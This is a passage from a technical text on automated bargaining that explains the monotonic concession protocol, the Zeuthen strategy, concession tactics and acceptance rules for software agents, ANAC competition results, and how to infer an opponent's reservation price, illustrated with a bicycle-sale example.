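The eBay bargainers also like to make and accept offers halfway between the two most recent ones. If the ask is 95 and the bid is 65, the halfway offer is 80. The similarity to Nash's even split is accidental, because the eBay rule divides the distance between the offers, while Nash's solution divides the distance between the limits, which neither party can see. If the seller had asked 105, the halfway price would have been 85, even with the same limits. A seller who expects the buyer to split the difference therefore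 has a reason to open high, but not so high that the buyer leaves.

Backus and colleagues conclude that norms of behaviour are important to whether bargaining succeeds. The data can't show whether people follow these norms because they think them fair or because they expect the other side to insist on them. The reason matters little to someone designing a negotiator. A seller who answers every concession by standing firm may reason correctly about the buyer's limit and still lose the sale because the buyer expected something in return.

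## The monotonic concession protocol and the Zeuthen strategy

The theories so far try to explain why a bargainer would concede, but a computer scientist who builds negotiating programs can write concession into the rules. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, did this for two postmen who can swap letters before setting out, each gaining the walking distance he saves. They restated their rules in the 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*, and the rules became a textbook example under the name monotonic concession protocol.

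Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, describe the intended users as representatives of several companies who meet to agree on public rules, then go home and write programs that serve their own firms. The rules should therefore lead to good deals, and no company should gain by secretly programming something other than the agreed strategy.

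### The rules

The protocol uses the repeated simultaneous offers described earlier. For the bicycle, we allow whole-number prices from 60 to 100. Each party chooses any opening price, and in every later round it must either concede or repeat its last price. The talks end in a deal once the bid reaches the ask, and they fail if both parties repeat their prices in the same round.

Versions of the protocol differ on what happens when the offers cross. The usual version chooses between the two prices by coin toss. The 1989 version picks the price with the larger product of the two parties' gains, and tosses a coin only if the products are equal. If the buyer bids 82 just as the seller comes down to 79, the product is 396 at 82 and 399 at 79, so the 1989 version sets the price at 79.

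The talks always end because every round after the first either ends them or narrows the gap between the ask and the bid by at least 1. The gap is at most 40 in the first round, so by round 41 the parties have either failed or met. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, gives the general reason that each concession offers the other party a deal it ranks higher, and the number of possible deals is finite. If prices could be any fraction, the seller could come down from 95 by 5, then by 2.5, then by 1.25, and so on, without ever reaching 85. A designer therefore needs to set a smallest price step or a deadline.

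### Willingness to risk conflict

The protocol leaves each party to decide when to concede and by how much. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed an answer to both questions in *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare* (1930), which treats bargaining as a series of decisions about whether to concede or risk a breakdown.

Suppose the seller asks 95 and the buyer bids 70. Accepting 70 would give the seller a gain of 10. Holding out for 95 would give 35 if the buyer gives way and nothing if the talks break down. If p is the probability of a breakdown, the seller should hold out as long as

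(1 − p) × 35 > 10, so p < 25/35, or about 0.714.

This limit is Zeuthen's measure of a party's willingness to risk conflict. It is the highest probability of breakdown that the party would accept in order to insist on its own offer:

Z = (gain from own offer − gain from the other's offer) / gain from own offer.

The buyer would gain 30 at 70 and 5 at 95, so the buyer's willingness is 25/30, or about 0.833.

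Under the Zeuthen strategy, the party less willing to risk conflict concedes, and both concede if they are equally willing. The concession is the smallest one that leaves the other party less willing, so that the other party has to concede next. Here the seller concedes. An ask of 90 would make the two equally willing, so the seller must ask for just under 90, or 89 in whole prices. The parties then take turns conceding.

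| Round | Ask | Bid | Seller's willingness | Buyer's willingness | Next to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 70 | 0.714 | 0.833 | Seller |
| 2 | 89 | 70 | 0.655 | 0.633 | Buyer |
| 3 | 89 | 72 | 0.586 | 0.607 | Seller |
| 4 | 87 | 72 | 0.556 | 0.536 | Buyer |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 81 | 78 | 0.143 | 0.136 | Buyer |
| 11 | 81 | 80 | 0.048 | 0.050 | Seller |
| 12 | 80 | 80 | | | Deal at 80 |

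When both parties measure their gains in money, the numerator of the fraction is the gap between the two offers, which is the same for both. The party claiming more of the surplus therefore has the lower willingness to risk conflict. At the start, this is the seller, who claims 35 of the surplus of 40, while the buyer claims 30.

Attitudes to risk can change who concedes. If the buyer's utility is the square root of the gain, as in the earlier risk-averse example, the buyer's willingness to risk conflict when the seller asks 95 and the buyer offers 70 is 1 − √5/√30, or 0.592. The buyer now has to concede first, and the talks end at 87 instead of 80.

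### Why the strategy leads to the Nash solution

Write S(p) for the seller's gain at price p and B(p) for the buyer's. With an ask of a and a bid of b, the seller concedes when

1 − S(b)/S(a) ≤ 1 − B(a)/B(b).

Rearranging this gives

S(a) × B(a) ≤ S(b) × B(b).

So the party whose current offer has the smaller product of gains concedes, and its new offer must have a larger product than the other party's. In the example, the ask of 95 has a product of 175 and the bid of 70 has a product of 300, so the seller concedes. The seller's new ask of 89 has a product of 319, the buyer then bids 72, which has a product of 336, and so on.

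The products can only stop rising at 80. As long as the bid is below 80, an ask of 80 would have the larger product, so a seller who concedes no more than necessary never goes below 80. By the same reasoning, the buyer never goes above 80. At least one party concedes in every round, so the talks can't break down and must end with both parties at 80.

Harsanyi proved this result in general in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (1956). He first had to translate Zeuthen's theory into modern utility terms, according to Bishop's *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (1964). Zeuthen had reached the Nash solution two decades before Nash, by describing haggling rather than starting from axioms.

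The proof doesn't explain why the party with the lower willingness should give way, and the wish for the highest average gain is not enough to explain it. A seller who is sure that the buyer will refuse 95 should accept 70, and a buyer who expects this should refuse 95. But it is equally consistent for the buyer to accept 95 because he is sure that the seller will refuse 70. Endriss lists the other assumptions in Harsanyi's derivation: both parties follow the same rule, each correctly estimates how likely the other is to refuse, and a party is at least as likely to refuse when it would lose more by giving way. A seller who thinks that the buyer follows a different rule has no reason to concede just because 0.714 is less than 0.833.

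Endriss also finds a gap in the derivation, which assumes that a seller who accepts 70 gets 70. Both parties might concede at the same time, in which case a coin toss would decide the price. Accounting for this lowers the seller's figure from 0.714 to 0.556 and the buyer's from 0.833 to 0.714. The correction never changes which figure is lower, so the strategy still holds.

### Ties at the last step

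The Zeuthen strategy is almost an equilibrium, except when there is a tie one step before agreement. If the seller is asking 95 and the buyer is offering 70, a seller who refuses to concede gets nothing, because the buyer doesn't concede either and the talks fail.

Suppose the parties only use prices ending in 5, and the ask is now 85 and the bid 75. Both have a willingness to risk conflict of 0.4, so both should concede. The seller then names 75, the buyer names 85, and they settle the price by coin toss. But a seller who knows the buyer is about to concede would rather repeat 85.

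| | Buyer concedes | Buyer repeats 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller concedes | 20 each on average | Seller 15, buyer 25 |
| Seller repeats 85 | Seller 25, buyer 15 | 0 each |

Game theorists call this situation Chicken. Zlotkin and Rosenschein modify the strategy so that each party concedes at random in this last step, with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between conceding and standing firm. If the buyer concedes with probability q, the seller is indifferent when 20q + 15(1 − q) = 25q, which gives q = 3/4. Each party then gains 18.75 on average, and one negotiation in 16 fails at this step even though only two acceptable prices were left. The modified strategy is an equilibrium but no longer always efficient. In our example, a smaller price step works better because it lets both parties settle on 80.

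Even without ties, the protocol has many other equilibria. A seller who asks 95 and never moves and a buyer who soon gives in to 95 are also playing best responses to each other, since the buyer would otherwise get nothing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein are content with one good equilibrium because the designers can agree on it in advance. This works for companies that meet to set a standard, but a program that haggles with strangers can't assume they have agreed to anything.

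Parties who know both limits don't need to bargain in rounds. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's book also contains a one-step protocol in which each party names one price and the price with the larger product of gains is chosen, with a coin toss for ties. Neither party can do better than naming 80, since any other price would lose to it. If prices must end in 5, the seller names 85, the buyer names 75, and the coin toss gives each an average gain of 20, compared with 18.75 under the repaired strategy. Endriss acknowledges that the one-step protocol is simpler and has better properties, but studies the slower one because it is closer to how people negotiate.

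### When the limits are private

A seller who sees a bid of 70 can't work out the buyer's willingness to risk conflict without knowing that the buyer's limit is 100. The strategy therefore needs the same complete information as Nash's theory, which real hagglers don't have.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider adding a preliminary step in which both parties declare their private information, after which they bargain as if the declarations were true. In price bargaining, each party declares a limit and they settle halfway between the two. This is the sealed-offer rule that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed, with declared limits in place of the bid and the ask. A buyer who declares 90 instead of 100 brings the price down from 80 to 75. If the seller declares 92 at the same time, the ZOPA appears to be empty and the surplus of 40 is lost. Under the conditions of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem,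 no way of using the declarations can secure every feasible deal.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, describe the same problem for programs that share the cost of a joint plan. Each program has a reason to understate what its goal is worth, to bear less of the cost, but if all of them do so they may fail to agree. The paper compares a strict mechanism, which ends the talks if both programs declare that their goals would not be worth pursuing alone, with a tolerant one, which lets the talks continue. The strict mechanism is more stable because it punishes low declarations, but it also prevents deals when those declarations are true.

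Changing the form of the deals can sometimes remove the reward for lying. In one example from the 1989 paper, two honest postmen each save an average of 4 units of walking by tossing a coin to decide who walks the whole route. If one of them hides a letter, the other has to deliver everything else, and the liar saves 6. If the postmen can agree on a lottery with any odds, the same lie saves the liar only 3.75. A false price limit is harder to defeat because it moves the split directly. A large enough penalty would deter any lie that might be discovered, but a buyer's true limit may never be revealed.

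### Three meanings of monotonic concession

Writers on negotiation use "monotonic concession" to mean a requirement to concede, a rule against withdrawing concessions, or a pattern observed in people's offers.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin's protocol requires at least one party to concede in every round. If neither does, the talks end. The seller can therefore stay at 95 as long as the buyer keeps raising the bid.

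A ban on retreat only stops a party from making an offer that is worse for the other side than its own previous offer. Under this ban alone, the seller could repeat 95 and the buyer 70 forever. Designers who use it therefore add something else to end the talks. Zhang and colleagues, for example, cap the number of rounds.

Bargainers can follow a pattern of concession without a rule that requires it. Sellers on eBay tend to lower their prices and buyers to raise theirs, and the screening seller in the previous section lowers the price out of self-interest. In *Non-Monotonic-Offers Bargaining Protocol*, Winoto, McCalla and Vassileva give a simple explanation. A buyer who offers $10 and hears the seller insist on $20 becomes less confident that $10 will ever be enough, and so offers more. As they point out, this reasoning holds only if the buyer thinks the seller's limit is fixed.

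### Should the rules ban retreat?

Because the protocol bars both parties from retracting concessions, each offer is a lasting commitment. When the seller comes down to 88, the buyer knows that 88 or better will be available for as long as the talks go on. The buyer also learns something about the seller's limit, since a seller who would not go below 90 could not safely ask 88. Without the ban, a seller could ask 70 to draw out a serious bid and then go back to 95.

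Winoto and colleagues oppose a general ban on retreating from earlier offers, but they describe three kinds of bargainer that make such a ban useful. The first moves its offers up and down arbitrarily. The second uses retreats to threaten, delay or mislead. The third takes any retreat as a sign that the other side isn't serious, and leaves.

The main drawback of the ban on retreat is that a party can't correct a soft opening. Suppose the seller opens at 70, not realising how much the buyer would pay, and the buyer bids 65. The seller's willingness to risk conflict is 5/10, or 0.5, and the buyer's is 5/35, or 0.143. The buyer's is lower, so the Zeuthen strategy has the buyer concede, which it can do by accepting 70. The seller then gets 10 less than in the Nash solution and can't go back up. This problem doesn't arise in Harsanyi's result because each party opens with the best deal for itself,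 here 100 for the seller and 60 for the buyer. The ban gives less well-informed parties a reason to open at similar extremes.

The ban also blocks honest changes of position. Suppose the seller has come down to 80 when a dealer offers 90 for the bicycle. The seller's limit is now 90, so a sale at 80 would be a loss. The buyer would still pay up to 100, so a price of 95 would suit both, but the seller isn't allowed to ask for it and can only leave.

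Standing offers can also encourage the other side to wait. Winoto and colleagues describe a buyer whose deadline both sides know to be earlier than the seller's. If retreat is banned, the seller does best to wait until that deadline, because the buyer's offer can only improve. If retreat is allowed and the good is losing value to the buyer, the buyer can start with a high offer and lower it over time, which gives the seller a reason to accept early.

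To measure how much the ban hurts negotiators, they simulated negotiations in which both parties' limits rose over time, starting between $50 and $85 and ending at $100. A seller's limit can rise above the seller's last price, and the ban then prevents the seller from raising the price to match. The first set of 480,000 trials compared four kinds of seller, all of which chose their price changes at random.

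| Seller's behaviour | Talks ending in a deal | Average combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never raises the price, and never asks less than $100 | 94.9% | $6.66 |
| Never raises the price, but may ask less than $100 | 80.4% | $7.10 |
| Raises the price only when stuck | 97.9% | $10.05 |
| Also raises the price at random, to hurry the buyer | 93.3% | $10.11 |

In a second set, most of the programs reacted to each other's moves, for example by copying them. With the ban, 65 percent of the talks ended in a deal, and without it all of them did.

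The design favours the sellers who can retreat. Limits rise in every trial, so the results are weak evidence about talks in which limits stay the same. Both limits end at $100, which makes a deal likely for any pair that keeps talking. The simulation also treats a stuck seller as a failed negotiation, which assumes that restarting is very difficult. If parties could break off and restart without difficulty, the ban on retreating would make no difference, because a restart would let them name any price again. The harm from a ban therefore depends on how often limits change and how hard it is to reopen the talks.

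### Retreats that nobody intended

A bargaining program can take back a concession even when each of its tactics is designed to concede. Many programs average several tactics, such as one that bases its offers on elapsed time and one that copies the other side's concessions. In *Monotonic Mixing of Decision Strategies for Agent-based Bargaining*, Richter, Klusch and Kowalczyk give an example of a buyer that weights these two equally.

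The seller has come down from 30 to 20, and the buyer's last bid was 10. The copying tactic matches the seller's concession of 10 and proposes 20. The clock tactic proposes 11, so the buyer bids the average, 15.5. The seller then concedes only 1, to 19. The copying tactic adds 1 to the last bid and proposes 16.5, while the clock tactic proposes 12. The buyer's new bid is the average, 14.25. It is lower than the previous bid, even though both tactics increased from their own starting points, because the copying tactic started from the averaged bid of 15.5 rather than its own earlier proposal of 20.

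In simulated single-issue talks, these retreats were most common when one side's clock tactic conceded early and the other's late. They appeared in 30 to 100 percent of such negotiations, depending on the weights and the form of copying. They appeared in at most 23 percent when both sides conceded early, and never when both conceded late. Retreats can delay a deal, and they make the result very sensitive to the settings. In one two-issue example, changing a weight from 0.10 to 0.12 changed each side's final utility by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

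Richter and colleagues propose averaging the concessions that the tactics recommend instead of the prices they recommend. They warn that a program simply forbidden from going below its last bid may repeat the same offer for a long time, which could drive the other side away. In the example, averaging the concessions raises the bid from 15.5 to 16.5, because the clock tactic has moved by 1 and the copying tactic also recommends an increase of 1. In many simulations with several issues, averaging concessions increased both sides' utility, though it sometimes took away an advantage that one side had gained from its own retreats.

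A ban on retreat applies equally to both cases. The seller in the simulations by Winoto and colleagues raises the price because its limit has changed, while the buyer in the example from Richter and colleagues lowers its bid even though what it wants hasn't changed. A designer can fix the second problem inside the program, without a public rule that would also block the first kind of retreat. A public ban is most justified when the limits are fixed and the other side might use retreats to mislead.

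### One price and several issues

When the parties negotiate over a single price, it is clear what counts as a concession. A lower ask is better for the buyer and worse for the seller, so we can check the price, the buyer's gain or the seller's loss and get the same answer. This stops being true when they negotiate over anything other than a single price.

Suppose the seller of the bicycle can include a lock, which is worth 8 to the buyer and costs the seller 2.

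| Seller's offer | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 85 without the lock | 15 | 25 |
| 88 with the lock | 20 | 26 |
| 84 without the lock | 16 | 24 |

A seller's move from 85 without the lock to 88 with it benefits both parties, but a ban on raising the price would forbid it. Endriss counts this move as a concession because the buyer gains. By the rule in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1996 paper, that no party may demand more for itself than before, it is a retreat because the seller gains too. A move from 88 with the lock to 84 without it leaves both parties worse off. The price ban would allow it because the price falls, and it is a concession by the seller's loss but a retreat by the buyer's.

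The original protocol avoids the conflict by allowing only efficient offers, meaning those that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other. Every efficient offer here includes the lock, so the price alone again determines who gains and who loses. But to follow this rule, the seller has to know that the lock is worth more to the buyer than it costs. Richter and colleagues note that when the parties don't know each other's preferences, one side can improve its own position and the other may mistake the new offer for a fair exchange of one issue against another. A referee can enforce a ban on price retreats by reading the offers, but would have to know what each party wants to enforce a ban on retreats in utility.

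## Concession tactics and acceptance rules for software agents

A seller can use the Zeuthen strategy to decide when to concede only if it knows the buyer's limit. In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nick Jennings describe software agents that bargain without this knowledge. Their test case was the process British Telecom uses to quote prices for customers' networks, in which one agent buys credit checks from competing suppliers and bargains over price, quality, delivery time and penalties. They explain that such an agent can't calculate the best deal, because both sides would have to disclose how they score each outcome. The agents may not even know whether a deal is possible. They therefore use simple formulas, called tactics, to set the next offer based on the time left, the resources available or the other side's recent moves.

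### Time-dependent tactics

A time-dependent tactic moves the offer from an opening price to the reservation price by a deadline. Suppose the seller's limit is R, the highest price the seller would ask is M, and the deadline is round T. In round t the seller asks

ask(t) = R + (1 − α(t)) × (M − R),

where α(t) is the fraction of the range from M to R that the seller has given up:

α(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × (t/T)^(1/β).

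The constant κ sets the opening offer. With M at 95 and R at 60, the seller opens at 95 if κ is 0 and at 88 if κ is 0.2. The parameter β sets the shape of the path. The table shows a seller who opens at 95 and has ten rounds.

| Round | Late conceder (β = 0.2) | Linear (β = 1) | Early conceder (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.00 | 95.00 | 95.00 |
| 1 | 95.00 | 91.50 | 72.92 |
| 3 | 94.91 | 84.50 | 67.49 |
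| 5 | 93.91 | 77.50 | 64.53 |
| 7 | 89.12 | 70.50 | 62.41 |
| 9 | 74.33 | 63.50 | 60.73 |
| 10 | 60.00 | 60.00 | 60.00 |

Faratin and colleagues call tactics with β below 1 "Boulware" and those with β above 1 "conceder". They also define an exponential version, in which α(t) is κ raised to the power (1 − t/T)^β. An agent using this version with a small β waits even longer before conceding.

A seller who concedes late gets a higher price from a buyer who keeps raising the bid. Suppose the buyer opens at 65 and raises the bid by the same amount each round, reaching 100 by round ten. The late conceder's offers meet the buyer's at about 89 in round seven. A seller who concedes at a constant rate would get 80, and one who concedes early would get about 71.

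The late conceder risks losing the sale if the buyer has less time. If a buyer with a limit of 85 has to leave after round five, the late conceder would still be asking 93.91. The linear seller would be asking 77.50, which the buyer could accept.

All three paths also end at the seller's limit, so a buyer who knows the formula and can wait until round ten pays 60. Faratin and colleagues note that Boulware tactics rest on the assumption of a narrow price range, so the final offer is close to the first. With a range of 35, the seller who concedes late gives up more than 14 in the last round.

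### Resource-dependent and imitative tactics

Time is only one source of pressure. In a resource-dependent tactic, the agent concedes more as some other resource runs down:

α = κ + (1 − κ) × e^(−resource).

The resource could be money or the number of buyers talking to the seller. With κ at 0, our seller asks 93.26 when three buyers are interested, 90.26 when there are two and 82.12 when there is one. If a second buyer then joins, the ask rises to 90.26, which would violate a ban on retreat. Alternatively, the agent can keep the time-dependent formula and move the deadline. Faratin and colleagues make the deadline later when more counterparts are negotiating and earlier when the parties have already exchanged many offers.

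An imitative tactic bases the next offer on the other side's concessions. If the seller asks 95 and the buyer raises the bid from 65 to 70, a seller using this tactic bases the next ask on that increase of 5.

- Matching the percentage change, the seller multiplies 95 by 65/70 and asks 88.21.
- Matching the amount, the seller comes down by 5 and asks 90. Faratin and colleagues add a small random change to this version, to help the agents escape when they get stuck.
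- Averaging, the seller responds to the buyer's percentage changes over several rounds, so one unusual move has less effect.

The seller concedes more when matching the percentage because the ask is larger than the bid. In every version, the program keeps the offer within the seller's range, so it never asks less than 60.

Imitation protects the seller from a buyer who waits for the price to fall, because the seller stops conceding when the buyer does. But two imitators can also stop each other from conceding. Neither has a concession to copy until the other has made at least two offers, so they need another tactic for their opening offers.

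An agent that averages several tactics risks the accidental retreats described earlier, but it can change the weights during the talks. It might start as a late conceder and shift smoothly towards early-conceder behaviour as time runs out. Faratin and colleagues consider the variables too numerous and interdependent for theory to identify the best combination, so they use simulation instead.

### When to accept

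An agent also needs a rule for accepting offers. In Faratin and colleagues' model, an agent accepts the other side's offer when it is worth more to the agent than the offer the agent is about to make. If the linear seller is about to ask 77.50 and the buyer bids 78, the seller accepts. One round earlier, when the seller was about to ask 81, it would have rejected the same bid.

This rule uses the reservation price indirectly. The seller never plans to ask less than 60, so it never accepts less than 60. Two simpler rules lack this protection unless the designer adds it:

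- Under a fixed threshold, the seller accepts any bid at or above a set price. The threshold has to be at least 60, but a threshold of exactly 60 means accepting a first bid of 61 from a buyer who might have paid 100.
- Under a time rule, the seller accepts whatever is on offer once a certain time has passed. The rule doesn't refer to the limit at all, so the seller also has to check that the bid is at least 60.

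Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, compared 102 versions of these and related rules. They took seven agents from a 2010 competition and removed the part of each that decides when to accept. They then gave three of the best agents each rule in turn and ran them against all seven, which could make offers but not accept them. Each rule was tested in 2,520 three-minute negotiations across four scenarios, including a sale of bicycle components. Utility ran from 0 to 1, and failure to agree was worth 0.

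| Rule | Talks ending in a deal | Average utility of a deal | Average over all talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if better than own next offer | 81% | 0.843 | 0.683 |
| The same, with some slack | 89% | 0.830 | 0.737 |
| Accept 0.55 or more | 92% | 0.671 | 0.619 |
| Accept 0.90 or more | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 |
| Accept anything in the last 5% of the time | 100% | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Combined rule, last 2% of the time | 100% | 0.764 | 0.762 |

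The overall average utility is the deal rate multiplied by the average utility of a deal, so a stricter acceptance rule raises the second but lowers the first. No single threshold worked well in every scenario. The best threshold was around 0.6 for the bicycle components but between 0.7 and 0.8 for two people sharing a grocery basket.

The version with slack multiplies the value of the other side's offer by 1.02 and adds 0.04 before comparing it with the agent's own next offer. This closes more deals, but it can breach the reservation price. If a gain of 40 counts as a utility of 1, a seller who is about to ask its reservation price of 60 would accept about 58.43. This could not happen in the experiments, because every possible deal was worth at least as much as no deal. In price bargaining, the program needs a separate check that the offer does not breach the reservation price.

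The combined rule adds a second test to the next-offer rule near the deadline. If 2 percent of the time is left, the agent accepts an offer that is at least as good as the best one it received in the previous 2 percent. With several issues, offers vary in quality, so this test selects a good one. In haggling over a single price, bids normally only rise, so the latest bid passes. The agent then in effect holds out until just before the deadline and takes any bid above its limit.

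Waiting did well in these results because the scenarios had no penalty for delay and the opponents could not end the talks by accepting. Waiting until the last 2 percent of the time to start compromising would be risky with a discount factor or a buyer who might leave.

### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

The agents in that experiment came from the first Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual tournament in which research teams enter programs that negotiate with one another. Seven agents took part in 2010. The top three used acceptance rules based on both time and utility. The last-place agent did too, but Baarslag and colleagues attribute its low rank to a programming mistake in that rule.

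Time-dependent concession is still competitive. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report that two agents, RUFL and SAC Agent, tied for first place in the main league with a score of 0.399 each. Planning ahead mattered in this league because one agent negotiated with several others in turn and its score depended on the whole set of deals. RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals. SAC Agent treated each deal as though it were the last and used a time-dependent tactic, with a reinforcement-learning model setting the rate of concession.

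In the competition's supply-chain league, where programs run factories and trade with one another, the winners again relied more on simple rules of thumb than complex models of their opponents. The winner of the league's harder track focuses on calculating its own reservation price, setting its price floors from expected manufacturing costs and storage fees.

The latest edition ended in Bremen in August 2026. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), an agent's score starts with its gain over its reservation value, divided by the largest gain it could have made. The two agents then split an extra point according to how accurately each has estimated the other's preferences. An agent can therefore raise its score by making offers that mislead its opponent about its preferences.

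Practice runs for this edition show that conceding late is risky. In a run of 700 negotiations in May, ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) ranks a simple late conceder first of five agents, with an average of 5,075 points, and a linear conceder third, with 4,839. The late conceder's median score was 6,401, but it scored zero in at least a quarter of its negotiations. In a March run, it scored 4,686 points and came second to the organisers' default agent, which scored 5,155, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026).

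These rankings depend heavily on which other agents take part. The default agent came first in March and second in May, but last on the closing leaderboard, with 1,245 points. ChangAgent led that leaderboard with 5,154. The leaderboard, in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), covers 25,600 negotiations and is separate from the official final standings.

### How offers reveal the limit

In the competition, what an agent tries to hide is its ranking of many possible deals. In price bargaining, the secret is a single number, and a regular pattern of concessions can give it away. Suppose the seller closes a constant fraction f of the remaining distance to the limit in each round, a rule that also serves as a baseline in one of the benchmarks described later. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are three successive asks and R is the limit, then

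a₂ − R = (1 − f)(a₁ − R) and a₃ − R = (1 − f)(a₂ − R).

Dividing one equation by the other removes f:

(a₂ − R)² = (a₁ − R)(a₃ − R).

When we multiply this out, the R² terms cancel, which leaves

R = (a₁a₃ − a₂²) / (a₁ + a₃ − 2a₂).

For asks of 95, 84.50 and 77.15, the numerator is 189 and the denominator is 3.15, so the limit is 60. The buyer learns this while the seller is still asking 77.15, and can hold out for a price just above 60.

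Time-dependent tactics can similarly reveal the seller's reservation price. If the buyer knows that the seller concedes in a straight line over ten rounds, it can work out the reservation price from the first two asks. With asks of 95 and 91.50, ten steps of 3.50 lead to 60. If the buyer does not know β, it needs one more offer to work out the shape of the path. A late conceder reveals little at first, because its early concessions are too small to show when prices are rounded to whole numbers.

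Even slight noise can greatly change an estimate based on three successive offers. If the seller rounds to whole prices and asks 95, 85 and 77, the formula gives a limit of 45. If the middle offer is rounded down to 84, the estimate rises to 64.75. The formula divides by the difference between two successive concessions, which is small, so a small error in an offer causes a large error in the estimated limit.

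A patient buyer can reduce the problem by using offers that are further apart in the sequence. The first, fourth and seventh asks also follow the constant-fraction pattern. Rounded to whole prices, they are 95, 72 and 64, and the formula gives an estimated limit of 59.73. But the seller is already asking 64 by then, so random changes to the offers can hide the limit until knowing it is much less useful.

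Imitation causes a different error, which more data won't fix. Suppose the seller matches the amount of each concession, and the buyer raises the bid by 10 and then by 5. The seller asks 95, 85 and 80, and the formula gives a limit of 75. If the buyer had raised the bid by 8 and then by 6, the seller would have asked 95, 87 and 81, and the formula would have given 63. Both estimates reflect the buyer's own concessions, not the seller's true limit. The buyer can test for imitation by repeating a bid, because an imitator then stops conceding, while a seller who follows a fixed path continues.

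A seller can also mislead on purpose, by using 70 instead of its true limit of 60 in the constant-fraction rule. The asks are then 95, 87.50 and 82.25, and a buyer who applies the formula will conclude that the limit is 70. The buyer can safely infer only that the limit is no higher than 82.25.

### Shrinking concessions between people

People seem to make a rough version of the same inference. *The Impact of Concession Patterns on Negotiations* (Tey, Schaerer and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies with 2,311 participants in total. Some participants received offers with shrinking concessions, such as $1,500, $1,210, $1,180 and $1,170. This pattern signals that the other side is close to its limit, and recipients responded with less ambitious counteroffers. In the study that measured final agreements, they also got worse deals.

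The constant-fraction formula, applied to the last three of those prices, gives a limit of $1,165. A recipient who trusts the pattern would stop hoping for a much lower price, whether the seller's true limit is $1,150 or $800. Most negotiators don't naturally concede this way, according to Tey and colleagues, so a program designed to do so might have an advantage over people. Tey and colleagues found in their last study that recipients can protect themselves by setting a target before the talks begin.

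### First offers between people

Researchers have written much more about the opening price, which κ controls in the formula above. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combines 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It reports each effect in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 means that the averages of two groups differ by one standard deviation.

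| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Value gained by moving first rather than second | +0.42 |
| Value gained by an ambitious rather than a moderate first offer | +1.14 |
| Chance of a deal after an ambitious first offer | −0.42 |
| Recipient's satisfaction after an ambitious first offer | −0.40 |

First movers come out ahead in roughly 60 percent of negotiations, according to IMD's *The start of the deal*. The advantage was generally larger when the parties negotiated over a single issue, as in price bargaining.

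The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the averages suggest. Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and when Petrowsky and colleagues corrected for this, the advantages of moving first and of making an ambitious offer were no longer statistically significant. One correction reduced the first-mover effect to −0.03 and another to 0.10. For ambitious offers, one method gave an adjusted effect of 0.56, with an uncertainty range that just included zero. The correlation between first offers and final prices remained after correction, but it doesn't prove that high openings cause high prices, because a seller with a high reservation price is likely both to open high and to refuse low bids.

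The harmful effects on failed talks and on satisfaction held up better and remained significant after correction, although the effect on failed talks rests on only seven studies. The gains in value were also measured only in negotiations that ended in a deal. Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* reports the management scholar Max Bazerman's objection that leaving out failed talks skews the results in favour of aggressive offers. He adds that participants in experiments may be keener to agree than real negotiators.

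Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the one about price alone, 1,052 people played a buyer who could pay at most $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant, and received a first offer of $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Across the two experiments, higher first offers drew higher counteroffers, but they also made buyers angrier and more inclined to expect the talks to fail. The simulated seller rejected every offer below its own first offer, so the experiments measure how people react to an opening price, not what a seller who later concedes would earn.

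The relevant quantity for choosing κ is the same as in the acceptance experiments, the chance of a deal multiplied by the average gain from a deal. Suppose our seller gets 85 on average after opening at 95, and 80 after opening at 88. If the lower opening leads to a deal 90 percent of the time, the seller gains 18 on average. The higher opening is then worthwhile only if it leads to a deal at least 72 percent of the time.

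## Measuring a negotiating agent when the limits are known

Records of real sales rarely include the parties' limits, but an evaluator who sets up the talks assigns both limits and can check every price against them.

### Two buyers in six negotiations

Suppose two software buyers go through the same six negotiations, each time with a limit of 100. One is eager and always makes a deal, while the other is firm, holds out for a good price and sometimes fails to reach one. The seller never accepts less than its own limit, so episodes 5 and 6 are no-deal cases.

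| Episode | Seller's limit | Surplus | Eager buyer | Firm buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | Pays 88, share 30% | Pays 70, share 75% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | Pays 90, share 20% | Pays 60, share 80% |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | Pays 96, share 20% | Pays 83, share 85% |
| 4 | 96 | 4 | Pays 98, share 50% | Leaves |
| 5 | 105 | −5 | Pays 105, loses 5 | Leaves |
| 6 | 120 | −20 | Pays 120, loses 20 | Runs out of rounds |

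If b is the buyer's limit, s is the seller's limit and p is the price, the buyer's share of the surplus is (b − p)/(b − s). The other basic measures are counts or averages over episodes.

| Measure | How to compute it | Eager buyer | Firm buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall deal rate | Deals / all episodes | 100% | 50% |
| Feasible deal rate | Deals in feasible cases / feasible cases | 100% | 75% |
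| Surplus share per deal | Average share over feasible cases that closed | 30% | 80% |
| Surplus share per feasible case | The same, counting failed talks as zero | 30% | 60% |
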